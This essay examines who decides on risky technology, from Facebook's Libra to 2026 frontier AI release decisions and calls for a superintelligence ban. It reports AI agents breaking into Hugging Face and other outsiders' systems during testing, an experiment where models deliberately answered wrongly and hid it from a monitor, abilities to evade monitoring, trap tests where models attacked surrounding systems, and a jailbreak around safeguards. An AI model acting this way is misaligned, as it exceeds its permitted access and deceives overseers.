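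The association would keep the interest on the reserve to pay its costs and reward its early investors, and users would earn none. Fortune (2019) put the number of potential users at 2.4 billion. If each held $100, the reserve would have been $240 billion, and at 2% interest it would have earned $4.8 billion a year.

A reserve that large worried central banks. If users had lost confidence and all wanted their money back, the association would have had to sell government debt quickly, perhaps disrupting markets. One critic quoted by Fortune pointed out that the members had only limited liability, so they might not cover a shortfall. In countries with high inflation, people might have abandoned the local currency, weakening the central bank's control over the economy. Officials also worried about money laundering and about giving Facebook data on its users' spending, soon after the company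 had mishandled their personal data.

Andrews recounts in *Done is better than perfect* that Mark Carney, governor of the Bank of England, contrasted Libra with social media. Carney said that governments were only now writing rules for social media, after billions of people had adopted it, whereas the terms for a new payment system had to be in force well before its launch. He told Parliament that Libra would be regulated properly or "it's not going to happen". David Marcus, who led the project at Facebook, replied that this was "not tough, it's right".

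### Pressure on the partners

Within weeks of the announcement, senior Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Facebook to halt work on Libra. Congress questioned Marcus that July and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, in October. Zuckerberg promised that Facebook would not help launch Libra anywhere until American regulators approved it.

Facebook's partners were easier to influence. On 8 October 2019 two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that companies joining Libra could expect regulators to look closely at all their payment business. All three withdrew three days later. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but PayPal had left four days before the senators wrote, so the letter can't be the whole explanation.

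The association tried to meet the objections in 2020 by planning coins that would each be backed by a single currency and by renaming the project Diem. It had applied for a licence in Switzerland, but in 2021 it moved to the United States to concentrate on a dollar coin (Central Banking's *Diem confirms sale of stablecoin technology*), so Swiss regulators never ruled on the application. That October, five Democratic senators called on Zuckerberg to shut the project down, according to The Block's *Diem Association confirms sale of crypto payment network to Silvergate*.

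In January 2022 the association sold its technology to the bank holding company Silvergate for $182 million (Banking Dive). In the *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey* (Diem Association, 2022), Levey said that a senior American regulator had called Diem the best-designed stablecoin project the government had seen, but that talks with federal regulators had made clear it "could not move ahead". Silvergate never launched the currency, and it closed its bank in 2023.

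### "A political kill"

In late 2024 Marcus called the project's end "100% a political kill". He had heard that Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, told Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, that approving it would be "political suicide". Marcus was not in the room and advised readers to treat the story with caution. He also wrote that the Fed then called the participating banks, and that its top lawyer read each of them a statement. According to Ledger Insights, the lawyer conceded that the Fed could not stop a launch but added, "we are not comfortable with you doing so".

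His story about Yellen is hearsay from someone with an interest in the matter. His complaint about the procedure is better supported, because Levey had described similar treatment nearly three years earlier. A bank that depends on the Fed's goodwill will probably not treat such a statement as only advice. Diem had no formal refusal to appeal against, whereas Uber could go to court when London refused it a licence.

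The regulators had a reasonable argument for waiting. In November 2021 a group of senior financial officials asked Congress to allow only insured banks to issue stablecoins and to limit their ties to commercial companies. If Diem had launched before Congress decided, it might have grown too large to restrict, as Uber had in many cities. But that argument would have justified an open, temporary moratorium with published reasons, not private telephone calls. Elected senators may criticise a project, but that does not entitle them to hint that regulators will punish its partners, even if the project is bad.

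### What technology firms may issue now

Congress passed a stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025, by 68 votes to 30 in the Senate and 308 to 122 in the House (Latham & Watkins' *GENIUS Act of 2025* (2025)). The act generally prohibits a public company that is not mainly in finance from issuing a stablecoin. An exception requires the unanimous approval of a committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Fed and the federal deposit insurer (Gibson Dunn's *The GENIUS Act*). Any one of these three officials can therefore keep Meta, Facebook's parent company, from issuing a stablecoin.

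Meta cannot avoid the ban by using a majority-owned subsidiary, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *GENIUS Act Enacted*. But the ban applies to companies that are publicly traded or must file reports with the securities regulator, so a privately owned technology firm may fall outside it. Technology firms can also offer their users other issuers' coins, though three years after enactment anyone dealing in stablecoins will have to use only approved ones (Morgan Lewis' *GENIUS Act Passes in US Congress* (2025)). In May 2025 journalists reported that Meta was talking to crypto firms about paying people with existing stablecoins. Meta said it had no stablecoin of its own.

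The European Union also requires prior approval. Under its 2023 law on crypto-assets, regulators must refuse a coin backed by several currencies, as Libra was meant to be, if the European Central Bank objects that it threatens monetary policy or the payment system.

### Why officials could act in advance

Regulators already had the power to block projects involving money. Companies that move money for the public usually need licences, and supervisors can examine a bank at any time. Facebook, however, didn't need any agency's approval to change the News Feed, and the FTC could act only afterwards, if it could show that Facebook had acted unfairly or deceived people.

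Facebook also needed other companies for Libra. Visa and Mastercard had large businesses to protect and little to gain from fighting their regulators over another company's currency. The experiment on users needed only Facebook's own software and staff, so Facebook could have run it even if Cornell's researchers had refused to take part.

Governments also had their own interest in stopping Libra, because a private currency might weaken their control over money. Andrews thinks they have cared more about protecting the financial system than protecting democracy. That seems plausible, though officials also had more experience of financial crises than of harm from social media. Facebook also gave regulators time to act by announcing Libra before its planned launch, whereas users learned of the experiment only long after it ended.

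Facebook's size and reputation probably mattered as well. Smaller stablecoins were already in use in 2019, and PayPal launched one in 2023 through a company that New York regulates. Libra could have reached billions of people within a few years, so it was reasonable to demand more proof of safety from Facebook before launch than from a small firm. But sending $200 abroad then cost about 7% on average, and a cheaper service might have saved migrants and their families a lot of money. American officials effectively decided whether the possible savings were worth the risk, and families in Mexico and the Philippines had no say.

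## Frontier AI models: who decides on training and release

American officials could stop Libra because payment companies usually need licences, but no American law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly decide for themselves what is safe enough. But in 2026 the US government made one company withdraw a model soon after launch and got another to let officials approve its first customers.

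OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, documented one such decision in detail. In August 2026 it announced that a model it was developing, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems on its own. OpenAI released the model 27 days later.

### Rules a company writes for itself

A safety framework is an AI company's own published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI published its first in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own.

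OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can without human help find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them.

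OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached either level. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and senior management makes the decision. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it has promised to announce any such change.

### From the first warning to release

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, some OpenAI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI tightened security for all its strongest models. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

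Astra's results in tests of coding and hacking then raised a separate concern. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities. Without an order from any public body, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring the model's actions and written reasoning, and promised to work with government agencies on testing.

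Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that many other jobs involving Astra had stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked. If an alarm pointed to a serious security breach, staff were supposed to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

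These measures were expensive, and it would be unfair to dismiss them as publicity. But the company chose them itself and decided when they were sufficient. On 28 August it restarted the large training run after putting its own new requirements in place. It did not need a regulator's approval, even though a mistake in training could have harmed outsiders, as the July test had.

On 1 September OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. The company's experts had tested Astra on real, well-defended software without giving it hints. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its usual defences, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests.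 OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of the evidence, although it could have called it mixed.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision. The company published only a summary of the report because the full version contained details that could help attackers.

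OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities. For everyone else, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more requests and ran software that could stop a task if the model seemed to be exceeding its instructions.

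### Testers without a veto

The monitoring was one of the weaker safeguards. On the day of the release, OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, the company told both models to get questions wrong on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

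The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra and found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time and did not finish testing Astra as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about whether monitoring would work in practice. It had no power to delay the release until it completed the tests.

OpenAI answered that Astra was less likely to misbehave in the first place. It had built traps in which a model given a very hard hacking task could attack the surrounding systems instead. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI designed the traps, ran the tests and judged the results. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

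The decision to release may well have been right. A drug company with similar evidence, however, would have had to persuade a regulator.

The US government reviewed Astra before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The review followed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, companies can give officials access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify.

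The order also states that its section on AI models does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The White House has not published the framework for the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how long officials examined Astra or what would have led them to object.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

The US government had already gone beyond requests with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 12 June, soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version called Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut down both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly check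 everyone's nationality.

The Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Such controls normally keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. American law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which helps explain how an export rule could apply inside Anthropic's offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export powers of this kind.

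The government was apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive* reports the company's argument that applying the same standard to everyone could effectively halt new frontier models. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but said this order did not follow such a process.

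Even if the Commerce Department had legal authority, it gave the people affected little reason to see its order as legitimate. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming compulsory licensing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report that officials had raised no objection when Anthropic told them about the planned release.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in February because it refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is no proof that this dispute led to the June order, but publishing detailed reasons for the order would have made that suspicion easier to dispel.

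*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. In 2023 a similar order from Italy's data-protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT for about a month, but only in Italy. The American order affected Anthropic's customers everywhere. On 26 June the company said the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and subscribers had Fable 5 back by early July.

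### Officials approve the first customers

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to The Decoder, Altman told his staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without the agreement of more agencies. Altman publicly said that he did not mind extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

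Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes the government's reviews as "nominally voluntary", and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) likewise calls the June order voluntary "in form". As with Libra, informal pressure left OpenAI with no formal refusal to challenge in court.

In late September, OpenAI then decided by itself to drop the planned release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product for safety. But OpenAI had set the standard itself, and outsiders had to take its word for how far the model fell short.

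| Model | What happened in 2026 | Who decided | Government power used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawn in June, back by early July | The Commerce Department barred foreigners; Anthropic then closed access for everyone | Export controls |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited at first to approved customers | OpenAI, at the government's request | Informal pressure |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released in stages in September | OpenAI's leadership | None; the review was voluntary |
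| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned release cancelled in September | OpenAI | None |

### Harm before release

Every decision in the table concerns release, but some of the harm in 2026 happened before a model was released. In several incidents, AI agents that companies were still training or testing entered other people's computer systems. The owners had not agreed to take part, just as Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to share a road with Uber's prototype.

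A regulator that examined only finished models would have acted too late to protect these people. The June order has the same gap, because it offers the government access to a model shortly before the company releases it to partners. A body meant to protect outsiders would also need some authority over how companies train and test their most capable models.

### What governments can do in December 2026

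Governments have acquired more powers over AI companies, but most are powers to demand information, and few allow a government to stop a model from being trained or released.

| Body or rule | Can it stop a model? | What else can it do? | Has it been used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, within the EU, but only after a company offers the model there | Demand documents, test models, impose fines | No public recall of a model by the autumn |
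| US Commerce Department | Partly, by barring exports and access by foreigners | Require export licences | Yes, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | They do not require approval before release | Require disclosure, incident reports or audits | California's has applied since January 2026; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Not in advance | Investigate, and act against unfair or deceptive conduct | Inquiry under way |
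| White House accord | No | Record companies' voluntary promises | Signed in September |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | Coordinate agencies and advise the president | Report due early in 2027 |

The European Commission has the clearest power to block a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. These companies do not need approval before release, but those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If the Commission finds a problem, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

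California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, so OpenAI's framework is no longer purely voluntary. But OpenAI still writes the framework, and no Californian official had to approve Astra.

New York came closer to creating a power to block releases. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden companies to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's, which contains no such ban. Illinois has since adopted its own law on frontier AI.

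Congress could override these laws, but has been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law, so California's remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

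Federal officials have otherwise relied mostly on persuasion and existing powers. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. The next day an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

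On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the force is supposed to consult, including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and is not meant to be a conventional regulator.

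Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, is also a member of a task force whose job is to keep the United States ahead in AI. The FTC is investigating AI companies, and his two duties could conflict if it found a reason to slow a leading company down.

### The case for prior approval

The main argument for prior approval is that companies should not judge risks from which they profit. OpenAI loses time and money if it delays a model, but if it releases the model too early, much of the harm may fall on hospitals, banks and others that never chose to use it. OpenAI's managers may be sincere and still find the case for release more convincing than an outsider would.

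Companies also decide which test results count as dangerous. OpenAI introduced three new tests of whether Astra had design skills that might help someone create a biological weapon. It described the danger levels as preliminary and difficult to set, and based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra did not reach the danger level on any of the tests, which is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI chose both the tests and the levels.

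Competition between AI companies makes the release of a dangerous model more likely, because one company can release it even if all the others judge the risk too high (the "unilateralist's curse"). A more cautious company may then decide that holding back achieves nothing. A regulator with authority over all the companies could remove that excuse, at least within one country.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded much of this in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

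Evaluators inside OpenAI might have had the time that the British testers lacked. But if the company can overrule them or send them away, the arrangement is still self-regulation, though a better form than Facebook's internal review panel. Prior approval would give an outsider the final decision. It would be much milder than the ban on superintelligence that some campaigners want, because a company could go ahead once it had shown that its model was safe enough.

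### The case against it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should prioritise resilience over restricting AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they think it is better to rely on defences that act after the email is sent, namely email filters and alert users. They also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power, and that a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everybody.

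Astra gives their argument some support. OpenAI told software makers about the flaws the model found in their products, and they could then fix them. Vetted security workers with special access could use the model to find and repair more. If officials had blocked Astra for a year, attackers might have obtained a similar model elsewhere before defenders had strengthened their systems.

Resilience takes time, however. A software company may fix a flaw within days, but a small hospital may not install the fix for months. This is a good reason to give defenders a longer head start than the few days OpenAI planned between Astra's release to its first users and its release to ordinary customers. Resilience also offers less protection when the possible harm is irreversible.

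A more practical objection to prior approval is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well enough. A drug regulator can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not. An AI regulator would have to rely on tests like OpenAI's, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra hiding its abilities if the model tried to. Prior approval might then become an expensive formality. But weak tests also make a company's own assurances less valuable, and they are a reason for more caution when the danger is severe.

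Regulation can also serve the companies it is meant to control, which economists call regulatory capture. Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI when he testified to Congress in 2023. NDTV Profit reports that critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of supporting rules that would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Small companies often cannot afford the lawyers and months of testing that large ones can. A rule that covered only the few most capable models would reduce this problem, since very few small companies can afford to train one.

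The events of June 2026 point to a different danger, that politicians will use approval to reward friends and punish critics. A government has a great deal of power over a company if it can choose the company's customers or withdraw its product without giving detailed reasons. This is a strong objection to informal approval, but a weaker one to a process with written standards and a right of appeal, which would have given Anthropic something to challenge.

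Trump and Clayton mainly cite competition with China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, arguing that the United States could deal with the dangers better if it led the field. A long halt in one country would give its rivals time to catch up, but a short review would give them much less. OpenAI chose to delay parts of Astra's development for several weeks, and the government's voluntary review can already last up to 30 days.

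Clayton has also compared AI to aviation, where the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The comparison helps his case less than he seems to think, because a new airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, and American manufacturers dominated the industry for decades under that rule.

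The objections are strong enough to rule out requiring a licence for every AI model, but not a narrow law for models at a level like Critical. The law would require companies to notify a regulator before continuing to train such a model and again before releasing it. The regulator would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to object. It would have to publish its reasons, leaving out details useful to attackers, and the company could appeal to a court.

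OpenAI might still have released Astra in early September under this law, but someone other than OpenAI could have blocked it. Anthropic would have received reasons for the order against Fable 5 and a chance to answer them. Its customers abroad would still have had little protection, because they depended on a government they could not vote out.

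## Superintelligence: the demand for public consent

The disputes over Fable 5 and Astra concerned models that already existed. Many leading AI companies also say they want to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Critics object that a few firms are knowingly exposing everyone on Earth to a risk of catastrophe that nobody agreed to.

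The word "knowingly" separates this case from CFCs, whose makers did not suspect the harm. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making its models behave as intended, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. That is about 1% a year, whereas the British nuclear-waste limit that Adrian Kent applied to colliders was one in a million a year. Hubinger's figure is a personal opinion, and many researchers think it far too high. Still, a company whose own safety staff hold such views cannot claim to be unaware of the risk.

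A rule requiring the companies to get everybody's permission would be too strict, since it would also forbid driving. Hansson's alternative, a fair exchange of risks, is hard to apply because people who die in a catastrophe get nothing in return. The demand for public consent is more defensible if it means that someone entitled to act for the people at risk should decide, instead of the companies.

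### A ban, a pause and a brake

The best-known version of this demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, launched in October 2025. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build and control it safely, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". One early count put the signatures at 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition.

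Both conditions have to be met. Scientists could agree that a system was safe while the public still rejected it, and an enthusiastic public could be wrong about the danger. But the signatories did not specify whose "buy-in" was needed, how large a majority it would take, or who would measure it.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a more cautious letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked Washington to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They wanted a way to slow this research if that later became necessary, but The Decoder points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

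That September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking the companies to negotiate among themselves a common pace that outsiders could verify. The letter's signatories did not want this to replace government action.

British politicians went further. More than 100 parliamentarians had already backed *Campaign Statement*, in which the campaign group ControlAI asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. The ban was in a bill that ControlAI had drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced three days earlier. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the MPs and peers also wanted Burnham to seek an international agreement while Britain holds the presidency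 of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and backbench bills rarely become law without government support.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Two months later, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause, regulation and a ban should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1" (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Democrats had just won both houses of Congress (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Sanders plans to revive the legislation in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

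| Proposal | What it would do | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Develop tools for slowing frontier AI | Nothing to end, because work continues |
| British bill | Ban superintelligence in the UK and seek a worldwide ban | A new act of Parliament |
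| American bill: pause | Halt training, modification and release of new models above a set size | A fully staffed federal department with safety rules in place |
| American bill: ban | Permanently prohibit superintelligence | A new act of Congress |

The effect of these bills depends partly on how they define superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the British bill defines it as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat human authorities. A regulator would have to test for this ability, and a capable model might hide it. The definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models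 already do.

The American pause would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Taken literally, it would stop a company from retraining such a model even to fix a safety flaw. After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute these models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Campaigners don't regard the milder demands as steps towards the same goal. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, thinks slowing down would do "nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). That is too strong if researchers would use the extra time to learn how to control such systems, but he is right that slowing down without further conditions could still lead to extinction.

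### Does using AI amount to consent?

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and its rivals. A defender of the companies could argue that these people have heard the warnings but still use the products, and that many of them pay, which helps fund the next model.

Their behaviour is good evidence that they value what the products do now. But someone who asks a chatbot to check a letter is not agreeing to whatever its maker builds next, just as Facebook's users did not agree to an experiment on their moods by accepting its data policy. Giving up the chatbot would not protect them, because superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who never used it.

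The philosopher David Hume made a similar point in 1748, arguing against the theory that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He compared such people to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep. The man does not accept the captain's authority merely by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

People can also use a product while wanting the law to restrict it. A motorist in 1925 might have bought leaded petrol and still supported a ban, because refusing to buy it himself would hardly have made the air cleaner. Even if a billion AI users had consented to the development of superintelligence, they could not have consented for the other seven billion people.

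### Have governments already agreed?

The companies can more plausibly point to elected governments, which know about the danger and have not forbidden the work, though some have considered doing so. Voters can remove both Burnham's government, which rejected Sobel's bill, and the Trump administration, which ruled out compulsory licences.

But a government can decline to ban something without accepting the risk on its citizens' behalf. On 30 November 2026 Burnham warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He proposed four international guardrails: AI that people can understand and control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and uses that benefit the public. He said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the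 public". A leader who says this has not given companies permission to take the risk. He may have rejected a national ban because he expected other countries to carry on.

The House of Lords had debated superintelligent AI that January (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but in mid-November the House of Commons had yet to hold its first debate on the subject, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). A legislature that examined the risk, voted to accept it and published its reasons would have come much closer to giving authorisation. No national legislature appears to have done so, and such a vote would bind only that legislature's own country, while most of the people exposed to an American company's mistake cannot vote in American elections.

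### What a refusal would cost

A ban would also affect people who want superintelligence. A patient with a fatal illness might reasonably accept a danger to everyone if superintelligence could find a cure in time, and healthy people who block it would be making that choice for her.

This argument depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths and that waiting ten years would make it completely safe. About 300 million people would die during the delay whom superintelligence would have saved. If building it now had a 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 830 million, so waiting would be better. At 2%, it would be 166 million, and waiting would be worse. The break-even chance is about 3.6%.

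Nobody knows the real numbers, and the calculation leaves out everyone who would never be born after an extinction. Counting them would strengthen the case for waiting. Campaigners say they would not restrict most AI, and Miotti wants work for defence and economic competitiveness to continue. The benefits lost through a refusal therefore depend on which AI the law restricts. The American pause would cover much more than superintelligence, including models that doctors and scientists might already be using.

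Others fear that a country that stopped would leave China to develop superintelligence. Miotti answers that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every nation, so a national ban must come with agreements to prevent it elsewhere. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, adds that countries in an arms race could lose control of their own military systems. Both arguments work if nobody can control a superintelligence, but if somebody can, the first country to build one might dominate the rest, and refusing to build one would be a severe disadvantage.

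Company leaders say competition stops them from slowing down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, lists several such statements from early 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. These promises require little of the companies while nobody else has agreed. If they are sincere, they are a reason to negotiate a halt that inspectors can verify rather than carry on without trying. The employees' letter, which Amodei also signed, warned that the world still lacks the tools for this.

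### What the polls measure

The Future of Life Institute commissioned its own poll of 2,000 American adults shortly before it launched the statement. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% favoured the status quo. The 64% either wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable or never wanted it. The 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The remaining 31% chose neither position.

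Gallup asked a milder question in spring 2025, in a survey of 3,128 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Of the respondents, 80% preferred keeping the rules and 9% preferred faster development. The question did not mention superintelligence, and people can support rules without wanting to prohibit anything. Most respondents also thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. Support for a ban might be much lower if a poll described it as giving up that lead.

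Politicians sometimes claim more than such results show. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders said that 81% of Americans thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI and that 70% opposed data centres in their communities. He added that 46 of 47 communities had voted to restrict data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Landes instead counts about 45 local ballot measures, with some 33 restrictive ones passing. Whichever count is right, those voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so their votes are poor evidence of their views on superintelligence.

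The polls suggest that few Americans want companies to move quickly without rules. They cannot show informed consent or refusal, because respondents answer within seconds and may never have thought about the question. The polls also leave out everyone outside the United States.

### Asking people properly

AI companies have consulted the public, but on narrower questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company trained an experimental model on the public's principles and later added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models. In 2025 OpenAI compared its rules with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some of the rules.

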